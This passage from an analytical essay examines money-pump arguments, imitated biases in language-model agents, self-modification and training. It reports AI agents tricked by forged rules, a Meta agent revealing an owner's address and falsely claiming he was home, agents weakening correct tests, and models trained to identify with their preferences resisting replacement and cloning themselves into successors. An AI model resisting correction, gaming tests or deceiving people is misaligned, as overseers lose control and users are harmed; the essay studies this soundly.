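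The study included no purchases and no human answers, so the claim that the person bears the error is an inference about what would happen if a program acted on the estimates. If the person's own preferences fit a single utility function of the kind tested, at least some of the model's estimates must be wrong, but the study can't show which. Ford and colleagues add that people also answer such questions inconsistently, and that no one has yet checked whether the models do worse than the people they stand in for.

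In Project Deal, one employee did have to live with a misjudged purchase. Claude bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### An agent that needs its budget

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Willison's blog post *Project Vend* quotes part of the prompt, which described the model as the owner of the business, required it to make a profit, and included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Claudius is closer to the classical case than the purchasing agent is, because the persona needs money to carry out its task.

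For such an agent, an average loss of $12.50 can understate the harm. Suppose the shop holds C, has $25 in cash and owes a supplier $20 on the day of the draw. If it keeps C, it can pay the supplier whatever card comes up. If it pays $10 to swap C for D, it has a 75% chance of winning nothing and being left with $15, which is not enough. An agent that took this into account would refuse the swap, even if it preferred D to C when asked about the two gambles alone, so needing the money also makes the pump harder to run.

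That protection works only if the agent keeps track of its balance. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4, given coins to spend in an experiment, sometimes acted as if it had run out, even though it had plenty left and was told its balance. That mistake would make an agent too cautious, but overestimating its balance would leave it open to exploitation by the trader.

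It is also unclear which aims are the persona's own. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led Claudius to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If the persona values a pleased customer more than the profit on a sale, a discount is not a loss to the persona, but it is still a loss to whoever supplied the budget. If the persona aims for profit, as the prompt instructs, the same discount is a loss to both. We can't tell from the discount alone which aim the persona has.

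Claudius's losses could carry over to later contexts. Because the full history would not fit in the context, it had a tool for keeping notes, including the shop's balance and projected cash flow. A later context could therefore start with both the lower balance and some explanation of it. The balance can also carry over without the explanation. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs employee says that Mona, a Gemini agent running a café in Stockholm, forgot its past orders once they left its context window. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and later contexts had the gloves and a smaller budget but no memory of the order.

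Bankruptcy would end the shop, and perhaps the persona with it. The same weights would go on answering other users.

### Whether the chooser has to lose

Buchanan and Foster call a lack of transitivity an economic liability, because a trader with a money pump could "systematically extract wealth from the principal". The principal has the same reason to limit the model's spending or replace the model whether or not it has preferences.

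A loss to the principal does not show that the chooser is irrational. Gustafsson's argument requires the chooser to end up worse off, by its own preferences, than it would have been under another plan. A clerk who doesn't care about the firm's money can lose it on card bets without acting against their own preferences. The clerk is negligent, but the losses don't show that those preferences are inconsistent.

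This objection does not apply to every agent that trades with someone else's money, because preferences need not be selfish. A trustee may want a child's savings to grow and, on the child's behalf, prefer A to B and D to C. A trader can pump this trustee in the full classical sense, even though the trustee loses none of their own money. Whether the objection applies therefore depends on whether the chooser prefers the account to hold more money, not on who owns the account.

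This is hard to establish for a language model with an imitated bias. If the model writes that it wants the best deal for its principal and then pays to swap B for A, the statement and the choice may both be predictions of what the character it is imitating would say and do.

### Agents that lost money

A trader who runs a money pump gets the original ticket back and keeps the fees, whereas a customer who talks a shopkeeper into a discount leaves with the goods. By that test, Claudius's losses came from persuasion and poor management, not from a money pump.

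Anthropic's employees persuaded Claudius to issue discount codes and give away some items, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the steepest fall in the shop's value came from a batch that it sold for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The missed profit of about $85 is nearly seven times the expected loss from the two card swaps.

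After an employee pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days. Someone might have exploited this by buying cubes at a discount and selling them back at full price, but Anthropic describes no such trades.

The shop did better in a second phase, with newer models, better tools and a requirement to check prices before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When one instance of a model supervises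 another, it may fail to correct the biases they share.

Humans had to correct both agents at times. Cash was ready to fix a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions and settle the difference in January, until an employee explained that US law bans onion futures. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Neither case was a money pump, because the onion contract was a gamble on the price of onions and the gold purchases would have exploited a bad quote rather than a cycle in the agent's preferences.

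Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* were harder on Claudius. In an article carried by To Vima, Joanna Stern describes how one colleague invented a compliance rule to get Claudius to stop charging for goods. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave them away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. After Claudius moved to a newer model and the agent Cash was put in charge, another colleague forged board minutes suspending all for-profit sales, and both agents accepted them. These colleagues persuaded the agents by deceiving them, which a money pump does not need to do.

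Sometimes the other party only has to ask. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes how Meta's agent Muse accepted an offer for a Toronto man's keyboard and gave the buyer his home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, the agent messaged him, claiming that the owner was there. The owner knew nothing about it, and he was the one who lost privacy and safety.

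In Project Deal, weaker agents got worse prices through ordinary bargaining. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with Claude Opus 4.5 representing every employee and twice with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 representing some of them. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs went ahead, so nobody lost money by having the weaker agent.

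Haiku's clients would have struggled to correct the problem, because they could not step in during the trading and didn't seem to notice the disadvantage afterwards. They rated their deals as fair as Opus's clients rated theirs. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Andon Labs noticed the losses at its café. According to a slide from a talk by its co-founder Lukas Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro over-ordered, "was easy to fool" and lost about $6,000 before fixed costs. Being easy to fool suggests deception by others, but buying thousands of gloves was bad management. The correction came from people at Andon Labs who could see the accounts. They replaced Gemini with a GPT model, and the results improved modestly. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that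 the café was still unprofitable in November 2026. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

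## Whether the system would have motive and means to change itself

People at Andon Labs, not the Gemini agent, noticed the café's losses and changed the model. According to the self-modification argument, a capable enough system would find and correct such a fault on its own.

### Why a system might rewrite itself

Omohundro argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself, because making its algorithms more efficient improves its performance from then on. But an accidental change to its goals would last just as long, so he expects the system to study itself in detail before it changes anything. He also expects it to write its goals down clearly as a utility function, because later revisions could destroy goals that are only implicit in a complicated algorithm. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind his talk, he calls these tendencies "drives" because he expects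 them to appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

The argument is about a system that has formal models of its program, logic and hardware and can change every aspect of itself, as Omohundro describes in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). He said that no such system existed yet. A language model trading card tickets isn't one either, since in an ordinary call it cannot read its weights, and its output changes only the context. But Omohundro (2008) also points out that people, who cannot edit their mental "machine code", have found other ways to change themselves, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Notes and standing instructions might give a language model a similar way to change itself.

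Stuart Armstrong makes a more guarded claim in the forum post *Closest stable alternative preferences*. He calls it almost a theorem that an agent which maximises expected utility will stay that way if it can modify itself. This has several caveats, including that other agents must care only about its decisions and not about its internal structure. He thinks the reverse is somewhat stronger: an agent that does not maximise expected utility is under pressure to become one that behaves as if it did. The pressure depends on how likely the agent is to meet money pumps, and ranges from none for an agent that makes one decision to a lot for one that makes trillions of related decisions.

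"Pressure" could just mean that the agent keeps losing money. Five things have to be true for the agent to change itself because of those losses.

1. The system foresees how it will choose at a later choice point.
2. It judges the result worse than another available result, by its present ranking.
3. It cares about what happens at that later time.
4. It can alter the disposition that will produce the choice.
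5. The alteration lasts until the choice point arrives.

The present ranking matters because a system that can rewrite itself has an easier way to stop counting something as a loss, which is to change its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, raise the possibility that intelligent systems will change their goals to ones that are easier to achieve. The professor with cyclic preferences could stop caring about money, and the dean's fees would then no longer count as a loss, though the professor would still be three dollars worse off by the present ranking.

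### Which change the money pump calls for

The sophisticated chooser prefers the sure $3,000 (A) to the 80% gamble (B), but D to C. It holds D, foresees that it will swap B for A if the card is a heart, and pays $10 to prevent this. Suppose it could instead rewrite itself before the draw, and the rewrite would last until the trader turned over the card. The table compares three possible rewrites with making no change.

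| What the chooser rewrites | Result of the card bet | Choice between A and B alone | Choice between C and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | D, less $10 | A | D |
| Only its choice after a heart, from A to B | D | A | D |
| Its ranking of A and B everywhere | D | B | D |
| Its ranking of C and D everywhere | C | A | C |

The best of these options by the chooser's present ranking is to change only the choice after a heart. The chooser then gets D for free and still takes A when someone offers A and B on their own.

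The chooser could also save the $10 by reversing its ranking of A and B everywhere, but it would then pick B over A in ordinary choices, which it now considers a mistake. If A is worth $30 more to it than B, the reversal is worthwhile only if it expects more than three card bets for every ordinary choice between the two. Reversing its ranking of C and D is worse than doing nothing, because the chooser would rather have D and lose $10 than have C.

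Only the last two rewrites make the chooser consistent with expected utility theory. The money pump therefore first gives the chooser a reason to commit to a later choice, and only then, if at all, a reason to become an expected-utility maximiser. The commitment prevents this loss but leaves the ranking that caused it in place, so a trader might still be able to take money from the chooser with a different series of offers.

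Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a similar drawback for cyclic preferences. Suppose a system prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and designs a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack one of the three preferences. If it prefers X to Z, it will pay to get X instead of Z, which the original system considers a change for the worse. Bales notes that this assumes the original system cares about outcomes in the same way whichever system causes them.

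As with the paid commitment, a chooser that made a narrow commitment would want to undo it once a heart came up, so it would have to lock the rewrite or change what it prefers in that situation. A chooser that had reversed its ranking everywhere would not want to undo the change.

The narrow rewrite also requires the chooser to keep track of how it came to hold B, which is easy for one card bet. Armstrong points out that real agents have limited memory and can't consult their whole history at every decision. He suggests that such an agent might simplify its past decisions into a utility function that fits them. This seems a better reason to expect something like expected-utility maximisation than the money pump alone. But Armstrong reports that in doing so, an agent that roughly maximises one utility function might become an exact maximiser of a different one.

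He also describes two ways in which an idealised agent with no such limits could avoid losses. An "unlosing" agent keeps its preferences and a record of its decisions, and departs from those preferences whenever following them would make it lose something and gain nothing. An agent could instead make an "ultra choice", in which it considers every possible rule for responding to what it might encounter and picks the one with the best expected consequences. Because that's a single choice, transitivity and independence needn't apply. In the card bet, the agent would pick the rule that keeps D for free.

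Omohundro generally expects systems to protect their utility functions, but he too allows an exception for commitments, which he credits to Carl Shulman. A system in a conflict might add to its utility function a desire to retaliate even when doing so would leave it worse off, and then reveal the change to make its threats credible. The system here changes its preferences to affect a later choice rather than to make them consistent.

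Armstrong says only that the agent's behaviour will be "isomorphic" with that of an expected-utility maximiser, which allows more than one reading. After the narrow rewrite, the chooser takes A over B and D over C when offered them alone, and no utility function over payments fits both choices. A utility function that also counts the history would fit if it ranked "B after a card bet" above "A after a card bet" but plain A above plain B, and distinguished the prizes in C and D in a similar way. But Bales shows that if utility functions can draw enough distinctions of this kind, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, an agent that pays a penny each time to go from an apple to a banana to a carrot and back to an apple may value each fruit most at the moment it buys it. If Armstrong's prediction means only this, it can't be wrong, and a trader can't use it to predict what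 the system will do next.

### Whether the change is worth making

More broadly, Bales disputes the claim that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility because it would otherwise be open to exploitation. He argues that complete consistency would have smaller benefits and greater drawbacks than people assume.

Immunity to a money pump is useful only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Such a person can usually take the money another way, such as by lying. *Wall Street Journal* reporters got free goods from Claudius with an invented compliance rule and forged minutes, and consistent preferences over gambles would not have protected it from either. Bales also points out that company boards decide by majority vote, so they can have cyclic preferences even if no member does. Companies face fierce competition, yet many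 boards still vote, presumably because the cycles do little harm or voting has other benefits.

An agent can't use the effort it puts into becoming consistent for other improvements, such as understanding financial markets better. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent makes fine distinctions between possible states of the world, although the agent could approximate it.

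Omohundro can accept part of this, since he makes the incentive depend on the cost, and in the Stanford talk he treats thinking about changes to oneself as a decision that uses resources. Suppose it costs the sophisticated chooser $500 to check that a rewrite is safe. At $10 per card bet, the rewrite pays off only after 50 bets. Refusing to deal with the trader requires no checking, though the chooser may miss some good offers.

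The argument from exploitation is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover the continuity axiom. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a disaster however unlikely the disaster became, but this is not a sure loss. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may push advanced systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. Even this weaker conclusion rests mainly on developers' efforts and on competition between systems. In a footnote, Bales says it is unclear to him whether we should expect systems to modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

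### What a persona can change, and whether it would want to

The five conditions depend on how someone has set a language model up to run, as well as on what the model can do.

| Condition | A persona in one conversation | An agent with lasting notes | A system that helps to train its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the later choice | If the trader announces the offers | If its notes record similar offers | Only in general terms |
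| Judges the result worse | Depends on the character | Depends on the character that reads the notes | Depends on the character doing the research |
| Cares about what happens then | If the character does | If its task continues | If it cares how the successor does |
| Can alter the disposition | By writing a plan in its reply | By editing notes or instructions | By choosing training data or methods |
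| The alteration lasts | Until the conversation ends | Until someone deletes the note or the agent ignores it | Until further training |

Within one conversation, a persona can commit itself to a plan without access to the weights, since the plan only has to last until the card is drawn. If it replies that it will keep B if the card is a heart, that reply is still in the context when a heart is drawn, and may make the model more likely to keep B.

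Such promises can fail. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise later acts, and whether a model can identify the abilities its deployment gives it. It also cites work in which agents agreed to a procedure and then broke it. A persona that promises to refuse the trader "next time" can't keep that promise if the next offer comes in a new conversation with no record of it.

A persona that imitates a biased person may not want to commit itself. A nervous investor may think that taking A after a heart is plainly right, since nobody sensible would gamble with $3,000 in hand. After seeing the whole sequence, one such investor might decide that paying for D was the mistake, and another that they should have been braver and kept B. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* notes that people sometimes try to change even their feelings if they think those feelings are wrong.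 An investor who is ashamed of being timid might therefore want to lose the bias, while one who is proud of being careful would want to keep it. If a model playing either investor writes that it wants to change, it may be imitating that wish just as it imitated the bias.

A different persona might well want to remove the bias. A financial adviser who cares only about a client's average payment would prefer the model to take B. But the adviser is judging the investor's choice by the adviser's own ranking. If the adviser writes a rule and the investor later follows it, one persona has corrected another, which is self-modification only if the weights count as the chooser. The correction would still help the person whose money is at stake.

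When a model's cycle comes from imitating a crowd, it's even harder to say who would have the motive to remove it. A character with the ranking X-Y-Z has no cycle in its own preferences. It might want the model to follow X-Y-Z everywhere, but a character with the ranking Z-X-Y would want something else. Omohundro observes that a system's irrationality often results from conflict between rational parts. He expects such systems to become rational over time, but with a crowd of personas it isn't clear which one would rewrite the model.

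*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) suggests that a model's willingness to have its preferences replaced depends on what it has learned to call "I". Hao and Ho trained versions of five open models to identify with their weights, the running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues about identity, filtered to remove any preference or intention. They then described a maintainer who wanted to replace or end one of these things, and told the model that its performance would not suffer.

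The versions that identified with their preferences rejected a new set of preferences 24 percentage points more often than the original models did. The versions that identified with their goal generally became more willing to accept changes to everything except the goal. So a modest amount of training can determine whether the same starting weights produce a system that defends its preferences or one that gives them up. However, the models were only choosing between options in a described scenario, and the preferences were unspecified. A model might defend its preferences in general and still accept losing one that costs it money.

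### Agents that edit their notes and instructions

An agent with lasting notes can carry a commitment into later conversations. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports tests of this kind of record in interactive puzzle games. With an external record of its commitments, the agent never abandoned its plan. Without the record, it abandoned the plan at essentially every step where the experimenters could check. This extreme result rests on very little data, since there were only three runs without the record and one of them gave no usable measurement. It is still consistent with the idea that the model keeps to a plan because of its notes rather than its weights.

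Notes can also keep influencing an agent after the instructions under which it wrote them are gone. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. A second model rated how strongly the agent's answers on five business tasks showed the new style, and the rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0. The agent then built up memories over a series of interactions. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the rating fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the shift remained.

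However, the memories came from users who rewarded speed and confidence, and no agent in the experiment had collected the same memories under the original description. The remaining shift may therefore reflect what the agent had stored about its users, regardless of its description at the time. Either way, notes had a large effect on later choices. Because Tallam, not the agent, edited the self-description, the experiment shows that such changes can last but not that an agent would want to make them.

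A note can also affect choices it wasn't meant for. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) compared six frontier models with and without memories from harmless sessions. When users had asked an agent to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, it later skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from sessions in which agents had properly repaired outdated software tests later led them to weaken correct tests. Liang and colleagues found that agents overgeneralised both when they wrote memories and when they acted on them.

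In the card bet, the narrow rewrite may therefore be hard to keep narrow. Suppose the agent writes "after a heart, keep B" and later reads this as advice to prefer B to A in general. It would then choose B and D, which would make it consistent with expected utility theory, but the change would be a mistake by the ranking it had when it wrote the note. Misreading the note could just as easily lead to a different change, such as refusing every sure payment.

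*MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation that could come closer to testing motive. Each agent has a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Once an agent has enough important memories, it sees its original profile, its current one and some of the memories, and decides whether to revise the current profile. An experimenter could add the card bets to a simulation like this, keep a ledger of each agent's money, and read what the agents write after losing some.

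The wording of the revision would matter more than whether the losses stopped. An agent that writes "Keep B if I reached it through a card bet" has made a commitment, while one that writes "Choose the larger average payment" has moved to expected-utility maximisation. "Do not trade with this person" does neither, and for most agents it would be the easiest revision. The experimenter should also run agents that see the ledger but play different characters, and agents that lose the same amount to ordinary bad luck. If the unlucky agents rewrite their profiles in the same way, the revision is a response to losing money rather than to inconsistency.

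### Choosing a successor

A system that helps train its successor can affect weights, which notes cannot. Bales imagines an advanced AI that changes the algorithms or data used in training so that the new system has different preferences. The AI would be choosing for a great many later decisions at once, which can change what it wants.

In an online discussion of how an AI might build successors, one participant compared the decision to choosing a policy. Suppose someone with $100 can press a button that wins a dollar 60% of the time and loses a dollar 40% of the time. A cautious person might refuse each press on its own. But 100 presses gain $20 on average, with a standard deviation of about $9.80 and only about a 1.7% chance of losing money overall, so the same person might gladly choose a successor that makes all 100.

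An expected-utility maximiser that would refuse the bet at every level of wealth it might reach would also refuse the series of 100 presses. Whatever the first 99 presses had brought, the hundredth would lower its expected utility, so it would rather stop at 99. The same reasoning applies to the 99th press, and so on back to the first. An agent that wants the whole series but would refuse each press at any level of wealth is therefore judging each bet in isolation, as a gain or loss from its current wealth.

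The same shift could affect the A-and-D pattern. Suppose the successor will face 100 separate choices between A and B, with independent draws. Always taking A yields $300,000. Always taking B yields $320,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $16,000 and about a 9% chance of ending up with less than $300,000. A system that would take A in a single choice might want a successor that always takes B. If the successor also takes D over C, its choices fit expected utility theory.

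A long series of bets leads to consistency more directly than the money pump does, because it can give the chooser a reason to drop its ranking of A over B. The binding pump gave it a reason to change one choice while keeping that ranking. The long series also fits Armstrong's remark about trillions of decisions. But the effect depends on the bets being largely independent and small compared with the total. If the successor made just one choice for very large stakes, there would be no other bets to combine it with, and the system might want the successor to take the sure payment.

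Another participant in the discussion had already assumed that an AI would apply its risk aversion to its whole future rather than to each action separately. Such a system would already consider its whole future when making its own choices, so choosing a successor would give it no new reason to prefer B. The argument therefore works best for a system that considers each choice separately when it acts, but considers many choices together when it designs a successor. Language models might well be like that, since a user can ask for a choice between two gambles in one prompt and a policy in another. This would be easy to check by asking a model to choose between A and B, and then to write the rule for an agent that will face the choice 100 times.

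Hao and Ho also gave some of their models control over a successor. Models that identified with something that can exist in several copies, such as weights, a goal or a set of preferences, tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves. A system that identified with its preferences could have every means of removing a bias from its successor but use those means to pass the bias on.

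## Whether training would remove the bias

A system that helps to train its successor might pass on a bias or remove it, but developers change models' weights regardless of any system's preferences. How training affects a bias learned by imitation depends on what the training rewards. The test case is still the model that chooses a sure $3,000 (A) over an 80% chance of $4,000 (B), but chooses a 20% chance of $4,000 (D) over a 25% chance of $3,000 (C).

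### Predicting text and pleasing raters

Pre-training rewards a network for giving a high probability to what people actually wrote. Suppose the training text contains many accounts of people choosing between A and B, and 80% of them choose A. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. A network that gives A a probability of 0.8 has an average error of 0.50. A network that gives each option 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gives A only 0.2 has an error of 1.33. Pre-training therefore keeps the bias, because correcting it would increase the network's error.

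The network also learns in which contexts people choose differently. Decision theory textbooks explain why A and D are inconsistent, so a network that answers A and D when a prompt reads like a survey may answer consistently when the prompt reads like a textbook.

Developers then usually ask people to compare a model's answers, and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. These raters judge the answer, not the gamble's eventual payout. A rater who likes safe choices will prefer A. If the same rater sees little difference between 20% and 25% and chooses the larger prize, training reinforces the pattern of choosing both A and D.

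Raters who share the model's bias can strengthen it, even if their own bias is no stronger than the model's. In the standard mathematical treatment, this training multiplies the model's original odds by a factor that grows with the strength of the raters' preference. Suppose the model and the raters both favour A by 4 to 1, and the factor equals the raters' odds. The model's odds become 16 to 1, so it chooses A 94% of the time instead of 80%. If the model always accepts the first card swap, this change raises its expected loss from $2 to about $9.40.

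In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) measured how post-training changed a different bias, optimism. They asked models for the probability that a plan would succeed and, separately, for the probability that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, and they counted a higher total as optimism. They compared eleven pairs of models. Both models in each pair had the same architecture and pre-training, but only one had been post-trained for chat.

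Post-training lowered the total in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 percentage points, and raised it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. A lower total was not always more consistent, since the smallest Qwen model's total was already 12.4 points below 100 before post-training and fell to 21.4 points below.

Post-training combines several methods, so these comparisons don't show whether the raters caused the shifts. Two of the Llama base models also gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. When a scenario stated the probability, as the four gambles do, the chat models that Cho and Koshiyama tested repeated it. The study is good evidence that post-training can shift a bias in either direction, but it doesn't show how post-training affects the A-and-D pattern.

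### Scoring by results

Developers also train models on tasks with measurable results, such as whether a program runs or how much money a simulated shop makes. If the reward depends only on the outcome, a gamble's average reward is the probability-weighted average of the rewards for its outcomes. This is the formula for expected utility, with reward in place of utility. A model that earns the highest average reward therefore cannot choose both A and D under a single scoring rule, unless it is indifferent.

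| What earns the reward | A | B | C | D | Best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | 3,000 | 3,200 | 750 | 800 | B and D |
| Ending with at least $3,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | A and C |
| Ending with at least $4,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | B and D |

Raters can reward A in one question and D in the other because they judge the choice itself. A single rule that scores outcomes can't reward both. But a model trained on several tasks may be scored by several rules. It could learn to take A where the task requires $3,000 and D where each extra dollar raises the score, then keep both habits in a setting where neither rule applies.

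Money pumps would probably do very little to correct the bias. Suppose the reward is money and the card pump appears in one training episode in 10,000. Its expected loss of $12.50 then averages $0.00125 an episode. Choosing A over B loses $200 of expected value each time. If that choice also appears in one episode in 10,000, it costs an average of $0.02 an episode, 16 times as much as the pump. If it appears in one episode in 100, it costs $2, or 1,600 times as much. The pump would cost more only if the choice appeared in fewer than one episode in 160,000.

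A model that learns to take B for the extra $200 ends up with B and D, and the card pump doesn't work on that combination. Ordinary scoring may therefore remove the inconsistency long before exploitation by a trader would, even if the training data contains no money pumps.

The difference is even larger if the training records only what each gamble paid. B pays $4,000 or nothing, with a standard deviation of $1,600. After 256 tries, the standard error of its average payment is $100, so its $200 advantage over A is two standard errors. In the card pump, the payments have a standard deviation of about $1,300 and the difference is only $12.50. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the training needs about 86,000 episodes in which the model accepts the swaps and as many in which it refuses them. If one episode in 10,000 is a pump, that is about 1.7 billion episodes of training. A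 developer could avoid most of this noise by comparing accepting and refusing on the same card, where the payments differ only by the fees.

None of this helps if the training tasks contain no choices like A and B. A model that has practised only mathematics and programming has never been directly rewarded for taking B. It may still have learned to calculate before it answers, and the calculation favours B if the model compares the options by average payment.

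### Models that reason first

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models comply with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They tested completeness by asking the same question with the options in both orders, and transitivity by having models compare three options in pairs. To test continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. They tested independence by checking whether adding the same third gamble to both options reversed the model's choice. Models complied more often when they generated reasoning before answering.

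The independence result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. One of the questions also can't detect the pattern of choosing A and D. Its first option pays $30 with a 67% chance, its second pays $20 with the same chance, and both otherwise pay $10. The first option is never worse, so a person who chooses A and D would also answer correctly.

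Another of their experiments is more informative because it didn't give the model a goal. The model chose between a sure payment of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. With reasoning on, a small Qwen3 model switched from the sure payment to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payment became higher than the sure one. It also took the stated probabilities nearly at face value, whereas prospect theory explains the A-and-D pattern by people's distortion of probabilities. A model that chose like this at larger stakes would take B and D.

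With reasoning switched off, the choices often barely responded to the average payments. The weights were the same with reasoning on and off, so the improvement came from the reasoning rather than from further training. Any bias in the model's immediate answers may remain when a developer turns reasoning off to save money.

Good behaviour at $100 may not extend to larger sums. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that four frontier models became more risk averse as the stakes rose. A risk premium is the share of a gamble's average payment that a chooser gives up for certainty. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, it rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 10% to 24%. The paper says the cause could be human habits in the training text or caution from post-training, but does not decide between them. *Some Large Language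 Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) also offers only a hypothesis, that risk attitudes come from human text and human feedback together.

Reasoning also left some biases in place and reversed another. People usually ask more to sell a mug they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues found the opposite in every model they tested, with average selling prices below average buying prices. This reversal is easier to exploit than the human bias. If a model would sell a mug for $8 and buy the same mug for $12, a trader can buy it, sell it back, and make $4 each time. A person with the ordinary endowment effect would refuse these trades, because they would ask more for the mug than they would pay to get it back.

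### Penalties for inconsistency

Developers could also penalise inconsistency directly. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes three penalties, each of which is zero whenever a model's answers fit some consistent set of beliefs or aims. None requires a human rating or a known right answer. The first measures how much a bettor could win for certain by making a Dutch book against the model.

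1. Choose events with a known logical relationship, such as rain tomorrow and no rain tomorrow.
2. Ask the model for the probability of each. Suppose it answers 60% and 50%.
3. Treat the answers as prices. A bet that returns $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, a bet that returns $1 if it stays dry costs 50 cents, and a bettor may buy or sell either.
4. For any combination of bets, work out the bettor's profit in each possible case and note the lowest.
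5. Find the combination with the highest guaranteed profit, limiting the total stake to $1. Here the bettor sells half of each bet, collects 30 + 25 = 55 cents, and pays out 50 cents whatever the weather.
6. The guaranteed profit, 5 cents, is the penalty.

The penalty shrinks gradually as the answers come closer to adding up to 100%, so training can reduce it step by step. But it is zero for any answers that do add up. In a town where it rains every other day, a model that gives 99% for rain and 1% for no rain is penalized no more than one that gives 55% and 45%. Andrews stresses that consistent answers can still be bad, and proposes using the penalties alongside other training signals.

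The second penalty measures how far a model's budgets must shrink before the contradictions in its spending disappear. Suppose a model has $10 for apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys five loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys five apples. Both times it could have bought the other basket for $5, so the first choice implies that it prefers the loaves, and the second implies that it prefers the apples. The budgets must shrink by half to remove this contradiction, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty can be zero despite a contradiction if the other basket would have cost exactly the whole budget, but Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random practically rules out such ties.

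Such a penalty would have little to correct in simple cases. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on the underlying index, better than human participants. The study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and Andrews expects richer choices to reveal more for the penalty to correct.

Neither penalty would directly target the A-and-D pattern. The four gambles come with their probabilities, so a model could state perfect probabilities about the weather and still choose A and D. Andrews also cites Yamin and colleagues, who found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices. The third penalty comes closest to targeting the pattern. The model divides a budget between payments that depend on an event, such as the suit of a card, and the penalty is zero if one set of beliefs and one utility function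 for money, with no taste for risk, could explain all its choices. Andrews found no earlier tests of this kind on language models.

Andrews suggests training a model on several descriptions of each problem and counting any contradictions between its answers, which would discourage it from changing its choice with the wording. But he advises keeping the model in one role throughout each batch of questions, since it is not clear that a forecaster and a shopper should give the same answers.

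This advice is sensible for testing one chooser, but it misses conflicts between choosers that a trader can exploit. An investor persona that chooses A and C and a poker player persona that chooses B and D are each consistent, so neither receives a penalty. If they share an account, the trader can run the card pump by making one swap with each, as with the firm's two clerks. A company that runs both personas on one account would also need to penalise inconsistency between them, or stop one from reversing the other's trades.

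### What training has improved so far

Training has already made models' probabilities more consistent in several studies that Andrews cites. Using synthetic data, Betz and Richardson (2023) improved consistency by training language models further on their own outputs. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced a different fault by penalising the difference between a model's present forecast and the average of the forecasts it would give after seeing more data. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that updates its probabilities correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

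Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, without rewarding consistency, and the model also did better on a test of whether a trader could profit from contradictions in its forecasts. Paleka and colleagues, who devised the test, had found substantial contradictions even in models that reasoned at length, and had found that more consistent models tended to forecast more accurately.

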